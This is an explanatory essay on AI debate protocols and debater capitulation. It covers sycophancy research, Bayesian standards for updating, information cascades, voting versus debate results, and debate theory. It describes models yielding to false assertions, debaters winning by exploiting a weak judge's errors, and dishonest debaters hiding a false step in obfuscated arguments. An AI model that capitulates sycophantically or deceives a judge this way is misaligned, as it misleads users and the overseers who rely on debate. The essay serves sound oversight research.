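# Can AI debate protocols survive debaters that capitulate too easily?

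## What AI debate is and what it means for a debater to capitulate

AI debate is a group of methods in which language models argue over a question so that a judge, or the models as a group, can reach a better answer than one model would alone. These methods assume that a model will keep a correct answer when it meets a bad objection, but sometimes it doesn't. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave two copies of GPT-3.5 a school arithmetic problem. Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, Kelly says that Courtney overstated the audience by 20%, and the question is how many people came if Kelly is right. One copy set 1.2 times the true number equal to 48 and got 40, which is correct. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. Each then read the other's working. The first copy replied that the other answer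 was incorrect, but a few lines later it multiplied 48 by 0.8 and got 38.4 itself. Both copies eventually settled on 38, because the number of people must be whole.

The only opposition here was a rival solution that was stated without hedging and was wrong. One line of arithmetic is enough to check this, since 40 plus a fifth of 40 is 48, while 38.4 plus a fifth of 38.4 is about 46.

### Two protocols under one name

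Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures with different aims, and giving way means something different in each.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced judge-mediated debate as a way to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for a person to check directly. In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. Each debater is rewarded for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one can win only if the other loses. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, and after training they could ask it for an answer without running a debate.

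Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents found worth contesting, not a full comparison of the two places. If the first debater drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. The debaters, however, are there to inform the judge and don't need to learn from each other. The hope that they will inform the judge honestly rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

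Newer versions of debate often use a weaker model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which a proposer writes and defends a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic decides whether to agree. They speak in simultaneous turns, so neither sees the other's speech for a round before giving its own. The 2018 game used sequential turns, in which the second speaker has read the first speaker's argument. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect, and developers could use that label as a reward in training. This version is not zero-sum, because the proposer and critic can both be right and both win. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer to the judge and nobody replies.

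Multi-agent debate, the procedure in the concert example, has no judge and no winner. Several models first answer a question separately. Each then receives the others' answers and reasoning, with a prompt to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds. In the formal definition in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), a model's answer in any round depends on the question and on its own and the other models' answers from the previous round. The majority answer after the last round becomes the group's answer.

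This kind of debate aims to improve accuracy without further training. Du and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for two rounds. On arithmetic, debate reached 82% accuracy, compared with 67% for a single model and 69% for a majority vote among separate answers. On school word problems, debate reached 85%, compared with 77% for a single model and 81% for the vote, but the gap between debate and the vote is within the margins of error on a hundred problems. They also noted that their models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and that prompts encouraging more stubbornness produced longer debates and better final answers.

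Multi-agent debate therefore depends on debaters changing their answers, since the rounds of revision would otherwise have no effect. In the 2018 form of judge-mediated debate, however, a debater that changes its answer loses.

### Concession, persuasion, conformity, capitulation

Persuasion is a change of position caused by the content of an argument, while conformity is a change caused by others holding a different position, whatever their reasons. Either change can be right or wrong. A model can be persuaded by a bad argument, and it can sensibly defer to four independent solvers who all got another number. Capitulation means giving up a position under opposition when the arguments or evidence offered do not justify it. A justified concession looks the same from outside, but the arguments or evidence adequately support it. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with whoever the model is talking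 to at the expense of accuracy, and it is one of several possible sources of capitulation.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe two contrasting cases in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. In the first, a model correctly identifies Brendan Canty as a musician, but changes its answer to poet when the user doubts it and asks whether it is sure. In the second, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, receives a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto, and corrects itself. They score the two behaviours separately. Unsupported yielding is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons under pressure without new information. Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when given evidence.

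A raw count of changed answers doesn't separate giving in to false assertions from accepting valid corrections, so it can make a stubborn model look discerning. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions less than any other model but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well and was considerably better at accepting corrections.

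Scores like these depend on an answer key. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that whether a change is warranted should instead be judged by the support available when the model made it. Credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. On that test, a model that a bare "are you sure?" pushes from a wrong answer to a right one has still capitulated. This is the better definition, though experimenters tend to use an answer key because it is much easier to score.

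The same authors doubt that a wish to please explains much of the behaviour. They told recent GPT and Claude models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief swayed the models' answers about equally in both cases. They think the models give an assertion more weight than its evidence deserves. If so, there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear when the other party is another model with no approval to give.

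Distinguishing persuasion from conformity requires a controlled comparison. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after only a request to reconsider, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. The model changed its answer in 37% of cases when simply asked to reconsider. In 29% of the remaining cases, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing the answers alone, which is conformity in a strict sense. In a smaller number, it switched only when shown the reasoning. Those cases come closest to persuasion, although reasoning also differs from a bare answer in length and appearance.

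A model can also change its stated answer while little else changes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had joined a majority and found that, in all four models tested, they still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Similarly, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models under repeated pushback whose written reasoning stays correct to the end while their final answer flips. Unanimity at the end of a debate may therefore overstate how much the models agree.

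### How far disagreement should move a model

Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for revising a belief on new evidence, supplies a measure of how much giving way is too much. In odds form it reads:

odds after the advice = odds before × (chance of this advice if the model is right ÷ chance of this advice if the model is wrong)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 80% sure of its own, which is odds of 4 to 1. An adviser known to be right 70% of the time picks the other answer. The adviser would do this 30% of the time if the model is right and 70% of the time if the model is wrong, so the odds fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. The model should therefore keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 63%.

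If a second adviser with the same record independently reaches the same opposing answer, the same step lowers the model's confidence in its original answer to about 42%. Switching is then a justified concession, even though nobody has offered an argument. If the second adviser copied the first, the model's confidence stays at 63%. Counting debaters may therefore overstate the evidence when they are copies of one model or have already read one another's answers.

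Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested models against this rule. A model chose between two latitudes for a city and was then told a fictitious second model's answer and stated accuracy. The researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave each option, looking for overweighting, a shift in confidence larger than Bayes' rule allows. When their main model, Gemma 3 12B, could not see its first answer, opposing advice shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows. Models can also shift too little. *BASIL* (2025), which measures sycophancy against the same rule, found that the damage from sycophancy depends on whether a model ordinarily shifts too far or too little.

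Outside such experiments, as Shapira and colleagues point out, one seldom knows a model's starting confidence or how informative a source is, so the rule serves as a standard for judging changes and does not describe how models make them. A listener can also check an argument directly instead of relying only on its author's track record. In the concert problem, the reliability of the second copy hardly matters, because anyone who adds a fifth to 38.4 finds that the total is not 48 and should then barely change their view.

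### Where giving way does damage

If a debater is assigned a side, its only job is to argue for it to the judge. If it concedes to an opponent who is wrong, the judge hears the same case from both debaters and loses the advantage debate was supposed to have over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues bar their debaters from switching sides mid-round. This prevents open concessions, but a critic can still agree too readily with a flawed solution at the start or argue against it weakly.

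One capitulation can harm a group debate in two ways. Suppose three models split two to one in favour of the correct answer, and one of the two gives way. The majority is now wrong, and if there is another round, the model that still has the correct answer reads two wrong solutions instead of one. Wynn and colleagues recorded many such switches from correct to incorrect answers in groups that mixed stronger and weaker models.

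The judge can capitulate too. Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, and in two of them debate did no better than consultancy. In those two, the judges checked claims much less often once a critic had joined, and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. The critics in these pairings were also no better than the judges at telling good solutions from bad, so the experiment doesn't show which weakness was responsible. A judge that capitulates in this way is vulnerable to judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

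### Three views and what divides them

One view is that models should vote without talking, since discussion gives them chances to abandon correct answers. Another reason for this view is a finding by Choi and colleagues, reported in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), that majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. A second view is that debaters should compete before a judge, so that a debater who gives way loses the reward. A third is that discussion is worth keeping under strict rules like those that govern juries, such as an independent ballot, where each member records an answer before seeing anyone else's.

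*Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes the uncertainty behind the disagreement, which is that a clash of opinions may expose an error but may also suppress a minority that had the right answer. Which happens more often is an empirical question. It depends on whether language models give way too easily, whether they move towards the truth when they change an answer, whether models that already lean the same way push one another to extremes, and whether the verdict goes to whoever speaks last or longest. It also depends on which mix of models and which voting rule would let a correct minority survive.

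## The view that models should vote without discussing

The case for voting begins with a result from 1785. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right when each of its members is right more often than not. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an odd number N of people answer it without consulting one another, and each is right with probability p. Then

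P(majority right) = sum, over every k above N/2, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of N. If p is above one half, this probability rises with each extra pair of voters and approaches 1. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%. With 101 voters, the majority is wrong less than once in ten thousand questions.

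None of these voters has to be right more than 70% of the time. Independent voters tend to make mistakes on different questions, so most of them will be wrong on the same question only by coincidence. But if all eleven give the same voter's answer, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

A developer can apply this to language models by asking several models the same question, or one model several times, and counting the independent answers as votes. If the models read one another's answers before the count, the answers lose some of that independence, and supporters of voting think discussion seldom improves them enough to make up for the loss.

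### How sensible people come to ignore what they know

The loss can occur even when the people or models involved aren't too deferential. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that perfectly rational people can lose most of what they collectively know simply by choosing one after another. In their model, each person decides whether to adopt or reject something. Adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong, and everyone wants to be right. Each person receives a private signal that is correct with probability p, and sees everyone's earlier choices but not their signals.

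*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey, calls the first three people to choose Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose each person's signal is right 70% of the time. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it. Bob can work out Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

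Suppose Ann and Bob have both adopted, and Carol's signal tells her to reject. The starting odds are even. Ann's choice multiplies the odds in favour of adopting by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Bob's choice is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. He would adopt 85% of the time if adopting were right and 65% of the time if it were wrong, so his choice multiplies the odds by about 1.31. Together the two choices raise the odds to about 3.05 to 1. Carol's own signal multiplies this by 0.3/0.7, which lowers the odds to about 1.31 to 1. Adopting still has a 57% chance of being right, so she adopts despite her signal.

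Carol would also have adopted if her signal had been favourable. Dan, who comes next, therefore can't infer her signal from her choice. He faces the same evidence that she did, plus his own signal, which is no better than hers, so he adopts too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. Thousands of people may hold signals that would settle the question if anyone added them up, but none of those signals affects a choice.

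Carol has not capitulated by the definition used here, because the evidence she had justified the switch. So even a panel of models that weighed advice perfectly could fail in this way if they answered in turn and saw only one another's answers.

Cascades also start early. If Ann and Bob make different choices, their choices cancel and Carol is in Ann's position again, but this happens only 21% of the time. After ten people, fewer than one sequence in two thousand has escaped a cascade. The chance that a long sequence settles on the right choice is

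p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is 75.3% when p is 0.7. A long sequence is therefore wrong about 25% of the time, and adding another million people doesn't change that. Three people who write down their answers separately do better than this endless queue, and eleven do far better.

Surprisingly, improving one person's signal can make the group less accurate. If Ann's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Bob defers to her when they disagree instead of tossing a coin. The whole sequence then depends on one signal, and the group's accuracy falls from 75% to barely above 70%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still use a similar order.

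Stubbornness, on the other hand, helps the group. If everyone whose evidence is tied follows their private signal instead of tossing a coin, the long-run success rate rises to about 84%. According to the survey, people who overestimate the accuracy of their own signals are more likely to act on them, which leaves more information for those who come later.

Adding more options to the model's two does not always prevent the problem. Abhijit Banerjee, working independently, published a model in 1992 in which people choose any number between 0 and 1 and are rewarded only for matching the true value exactly. Some people have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, without knowing which. Copying an earlier person's number has some chance of being exactly right, while choosing a nearby number has almost none. People therefore copy the number exactly, and the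 group may settle on a wrong one. Arithmetic questions are scored in a similar way, since an answer close to the right one usually earns nothing.

The cascade argument assumes that people see one another's choices but not the signals behind them. If Carol could also see Ann's and Bob's signals, and everyone after her could see all the earlier ones, evidence would accumulate and people would eventually settle on the right answer. Debaters do show one another their reasoning, which may contain the evidence behind an answer, so a defender of discussion can fairly reply that the cascade model describes a badly designed discussion. But this reply works only if models use the reasoning they read, and in most of the switches to a peer's answer that Hao and colleagues recorded, the model did not need the peer's reasoning to switch.

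Multi-agent debate also differs in timing. The models usually begin by answering independently, so a developer has those answers before a cascade can start. Suppose five equally reliable models then see one another's answers to a question with two options, but not the reasoning. Each can do no better than adopt the majority answer, which a vote on the initial answers would have produced anyway. Discussion can therefore add to the vote only through the content of what the models write.

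### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with people. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns. Each participant in turn saw a private draw from it and publicly predicted which urn it was, earning money if correct. When the early predictions agreed, later participants often followed them against their own draws, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) replicated the result and also found substantial cascades when people were rewarded for conforming.

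Many participants did not follow the theory, however. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that in Anderson and Holt's experiment, people whose draw contradicted an established cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. That experiment used groups of six, which left little time to see what happened after someone broke a cascade. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences, but only 25 lasted to the end. People who broke a cascade held a contradictory signal 84% of the time, so the break was informative to everyone watching. New cascades then formed, and when the group switched answers, it went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

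*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind to measure how reluctant people are to follow others. A rational player should go against a private signal once it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players usually chose wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker estimated that they earned 53% of what they could have in these situations. Other economists have questioned how he estimated the payoffs.

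If Carol had the average player's threshold of 2 to 1, she would keep to her own signal instead, because the odds that it is wrong are only 1.31 to 1. She would then be more likely than not to choose wrongly, but Dan would learn what her signal was. People's excessive trust in their own signals thus costs them money individually but protects the group.

A group of language models may or may not have the same protection, depending on how the models treat advice. Kumaran and colleagues' main model overweighted opposing advice when it could not see its first answer. A group of models that did this would lack the stubbornness that breaks human cascades, so it might match the theory's predictions more closely than people do, or do even worse than the theory predicts.

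### Debate as a fair game

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with multi-agent debate. They tested groups of five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. They counted the five initial answers for the vote and the answers after two, three or five rounds for debate. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a single copy, for two rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others' answers, and for the vote.

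| Benchmark | Qwen, one copy | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one copy | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| School word problems | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Completing a passage | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
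| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Picking the better reply | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Voting has the higher average for both models and uses only five answers, compared with fifteen for two rounds of debate. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, below the average for one copy alone. Debates in which a central model merged all the answers in each round did worse still.

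The vote's advantage over debate is uneven across benchmarks. Qwen's debaters matched or beat the vote on five of the seven, though usually by only a point or two. Without the arithmetic benchmark, where debate scored 23 points below the vote, Qwen's averages for debate and voting are almost identical, at about 73%. Llama's vote still leads by about 2.5 points without arithmetic. These results suggest that debate added little on most tasks and lowered scores substantially on a few, mainly those where a single calculation decides the answer.

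These figures seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues, whose debaters beat the vote on arithmetic and school word problems. Choi and colleagues trace part of the difference to how a program extracts the final answer. With the older method, which often missed correct answers because of their format, debate beat the vote on word problems by 75% to 67%. When they told each model to put its answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94% to 89%. Some of the gain earlier researchers credited to debate may therefore have come from models writing their answers in a format the program could read after a few rounds.

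To explain why debate added so little, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of it. Each debater has a tally for every possible answer, and the size of a tally stands for the strength of the debater's belief in that answer. To respond, the debater draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that sum to 1, using the tallies as its parameters. It then picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. Averaged over both steps, the chance of giving answer k is simply its share of the total:

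P(answer k) = tally for k ÷ sum of all tallies

After each round, the debater looks at the answers it can see, including its own, and adds one to the tally for each answer every time it appears:

new tally for k = old tally for k + number of debaters who answered k

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five debaters starts with a tally of 6 for the right one and 4 for the wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of answering correctly. After they answer, each debater adds all five answers to its tally. If three are right, the tallies become 9 and 6, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. If four are right, it rises to 10/15, or 67%, and if two are right, it falls to 8/15, or 53%. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 60%.

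The result holds for any starting tallies. Let A be the sum of a debater's tallies, p its present belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. Its tally for the right answer is pA. If the debaters it reads are also right with average probability p, it will on average add np to that tally, and so

expected new belief = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the usual example. A particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but the process doesn't favour either direction.

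The martingale concerns a single debater's belief, so discussion leaves each debater's accuracy unchanged on average, but it makes the group's final vote slightly less accurate. Before any discussion, a majority of the five debaters in the example is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five have the same updated tallies, so an unlucky set of first answers makes them all less likely to be right. Averaged over all possible first rounds, the majority is then right 67.5% of the time.

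### What the martingale result assumes

The theorem requires that the debaters a model reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as the model does. This holds when identical debaters all read one another, or when none of them read each other. It can fail when debaters are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours, or when the panel mixes models with different beliefs. For mixed panels, Choi and colleagues prove a weaker result: the group's combined belief is a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all the debaters' tallies have the same total. They also assume simultaneous turns, so the proof doesn't cover sequential debates.

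A more important assumption is in the update rule, which adds exactly one to a tally for each answer, whatever reasons come with it. A correct derivation counts as much as one with a visible error. The model thus leaves out persuasion, the mechanism by which debate is supposed to work, so it is hardly surprising that debate doesn't improve beliefs. The theorem establishes that conformity alone cannot raise expected accuracy. Only experiments can show whether real debaters do anything better than conform.

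Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual debaters stayed almost level across five rounds on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. On professional medicine, Qwen's debaters started and finished at 80.2%. This is some evidence that models ignore arguments, but it isn't proof, since accuracy would also stay level if the gains from good arguments and the losses from needless capitulation cancelled out. But on formal logic, the average fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth, which is worse than the theorem predicts.

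On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen working alone was right 81% of the time, but five copies averaged 54% in the first recorded round of debate, and the figure changed little afterwards. This suggests that most of the harm occurred as soon as the models read one another's answers, before the period of steady accuracy that fits the theorem. If so, the martingale makes debate look less harmful than it is on such problems. Update rules that favour correct answers can also break the martingale by raising accuracy, and Choi and colleagues tried several.

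A few checks beyond the two small models showed a similar pattern. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school word problems and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 debaters, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on four benchmarks. The clearest exception was on the medical questions when Qwen's debaters played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. In that setup, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and the vote scored 82.4%. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, and a model that is better at spotting mistakes may gain more from reading the other debaters' work.

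### When models can see what other models chose

Choi and colleagues worked with panels of five, which are too small to show how early choices build up. In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reported an experiment with much larger groups in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a study in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unfamiliar songs from several parallel online markets, or "worlds". In the worlds where people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict.

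For the new version, the researchers generated 48 songs so that no model could have seen them in training. Each agent, a model with an invented age, country and taste in music, read the 48 titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided which to recommend. The researchers ran each of 13 models in one world of 1,440 agents that saw nothing of one another's choices, and in 16 worlds of 720 agents that chose in sequence and saw a running count of recommendations. Eight of these 16 were weak-influence worlds, which listed the titles in random order, and the other eight were strong-influence worlds, which put the most recommended songs at the top. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

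The independent world shows what each model likes when left alone. To measure how far an influenced world departed from it, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over songs of (share with influence) × log(share with influence ÷ share without influence)

A song's share is its fraction of all recommendations, and D is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. All 13 models departed from their independent judgements in both conditions. Under weak influence, their average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original Music Lab, and under strong influence it was about four times.

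Early agents strongly influenced later ones. The researchers tested whether a song's share among the first 30 agents in its world predicted its eventual share better than its share in the independent world did. It did for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 under weak influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, under strong influence. Its first 30 agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the 690 that followed, while the correlation between influenced and independent shares was only 0.12. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only when popular songs were at the top of the list.

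Human groups also tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, choices in the second half were closer to the independent ranking than choices in the first half. This fits the laboratory results, in which people break cascades because they trust their own signals too much. Some of the model worlds moved back towards independent judgement and others moved further away, and with strong influence the average change was close to zero. These results don't rule out that the models would recover over a longer sequence.

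More capable models were less affected. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general test of ability and its divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that the more capable model always diverged less. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced slightly more predictable results than people under strong influence. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, which is less certain with only 13 models. More capable models still didn't reliably correct themselves, but the trend suggests that newer models would herd less on a task this simple.

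The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. The people listened to songs and could sample as many as they wished, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. When the researchers let agents pick twelve, the effects were smaller, though the main patterns remained. Choosing songs also has no right answer, which is a more basic limit for debate, because following the crowd may be a reasonable way to find something others will like. The agents exchanged no arguments, so the experiment measures conformity alone and bears most directly on panels whose members answer in turn or can see a running tally.

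The number of agents who hold a view may matter, as well as their share of the group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but shared it much more often when 20 of 100 had. They tested one small model on four political posts, so the result may not apply to factual questions. If it did, adding debaters would increase the pressure on a dissenter even when the split of opinion stayed the same.

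### Where counting fails

The jury theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on a question with two options, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among eleven is right 25% of the time, and among 101 about 2%. When a question has more than two options, the right answer only needs to be the most common one, which is why Qwen could gain from voting on formal logic even though a single copy was right less than half the time. But if a tempting mistake is more common than the right answer, voting will usually select the mistake.

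The last benchmark in the table comes close to this. The models had to pick the more helpful or harmless of two replies. A single copy of either model was right less than half the time, and so was the vote. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which questions the majority gets wrong. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, in which case a panel of eleven provides much less information than eleven independent voters would.

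Voting also requires answers that can match. Choi and colleagues could not hold an ordinary vote when they asked models to summarise news articles, because no two summaries were the same. They instead compared the best single summary with the results of debate and found little difference. The same difficulty arises with a long program or a research plan, where voters must first decide whether each proposal is sound.

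Irving and colleagues proposed judge-mediated debate for tasks that a person can't judge unaided. If eleven people who can't read code guess whether a program has a hidden flaw, each has a 50% chance of being right, and so does their majority. A critic who points to the faulty line gives them something they can check. The jury theorem takes each voter's accuracy as fixed, but discussion may raise it, and the gain can outweigh the loss of independence. Eleven independent voters who are each right 55% of the time reach a correct majority 63% of the time. If hearing a good argument raised each voter's accuracy to 70%, their majority would be right 70% of the time even if all eleven always gave the same answer.

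## The view that rivalry between debaters prevents capitulation

Supporters of voting guard against capitulation by keeping models from reading one another's answers, while supporters of judge-mediated debate let the models argue but change their incentive to agree. In multi-agent debate, the group succeeds or fails together, so a model loses nothing by adopting a peer's answer. But in front of a judge, a debater who adopts its opponent's answer loses the debate.

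### Why conceding should not pay

Suppose the judge's verdict gives one debater a reward of r, between 0 and 1, and the other 1 − r. A debater that concedes to a mistaken opponent then gives most or all of the reward to that opponent. Training reinforces what a model did in the debates it won, which will rarely include conceding, so the habit should fade. This argument applies whether the habit comes from a tendency to please or, as Shapira and colleagues suspect, from giving assertions too much weight. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers, because the judge supplies the reward.

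Debaters that never concede are of little use, however, if liars win as often as truth-tellers, so Irving and colleagues also need their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The second objects that one step calls a software library that doesn't behave as the first model says. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

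If a conclusion follows from ten steps and is false, at least one step must be false, whereas a sound argument has no false step for a critic to find. The critic of a false conclusion needs to find only one false step, while the model defending it needs an answer for whichever step the critic attacks.

Irving and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. For a debate with one argument and one reply, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, state its central condition roughly as follows:

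an answer is correct if and only if some argument for it convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies

Longer debates add more arguments and replies in the same pattern. A debater with the correct answer can therefore always beat an opponent with a wrong one. If both play as well as possible, the first debater does best by giving the correct answer, and the debate is in equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone. With enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

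### A winning strategy still has to be played

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, know what the judge will accept, and play as well as they can, and that the judge gets the last small question right. If the honest debater concedes, it has abandoned its winning strategy, and the guarantee no longer holds for that debate. The theorem gives debaters a reason not to capitulate, but only training can make them act on it.

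Lechner and colleagues study debaters that must learn what the judge accepts. In one example, the judge hears the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If the proposer uses the conclusive argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the responder says. If it uses the inconclusive one, the judge adopts the answer that the responder supports. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which, so it keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses.

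If the responder always contradicts the proposer, every combination except the correct answer with the conclusive argument loses at once. The proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. But suppose the responder always agrees. The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. The judge then accepts the wrong answer, so the proposer has no reason to change it and repeats it in every later round. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are wrong.

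The responder loses every round in which it agrees, but Lechner and colleagues show that whether this penalty rules out capitulation depends on how one measures success. A proposer that always has the correct answer and a conclusive argument beats every possible responder in every round. If a developer ranks responders by their worst-case losses, they all tie, so one that always concedes counts as optimal. Counting only the rounds that the responder could have won, a measure called regret, solves this problem. Ordinary training is less vulnerable because it averages over the opponents a model meets, and many of them will be beatable. However, if a responder meets mostly correct proposers in training, it has few chances to learn that objecting can win.

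Rivalry can also slow learning when nobody concedes. In another example, opposed debaters that minimise regret give wrong answers in half the rounds in the worst case, whereas debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. The judge's errors can also do more harm than wrong feedback does in ordinary online learning, where the rate of mistakes can eventually approach the rate of wrong feedback. Lechner and colleagues construct debates in which each wrong verdict causes several mistakes.

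### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

The assumption of unlimited computing power hides another problem, called obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so that one of them must be false but neither debater can tell which.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which two debaters argue over whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. The honest debater must choose one range to dispute, which the dishonest debater then divides into ten more, and so on. If the honest debater has to guess, its chance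 of choosing a range with a factor is at best about one in five in the first round, since there are only two prime factors, and about one in ten in each later round.

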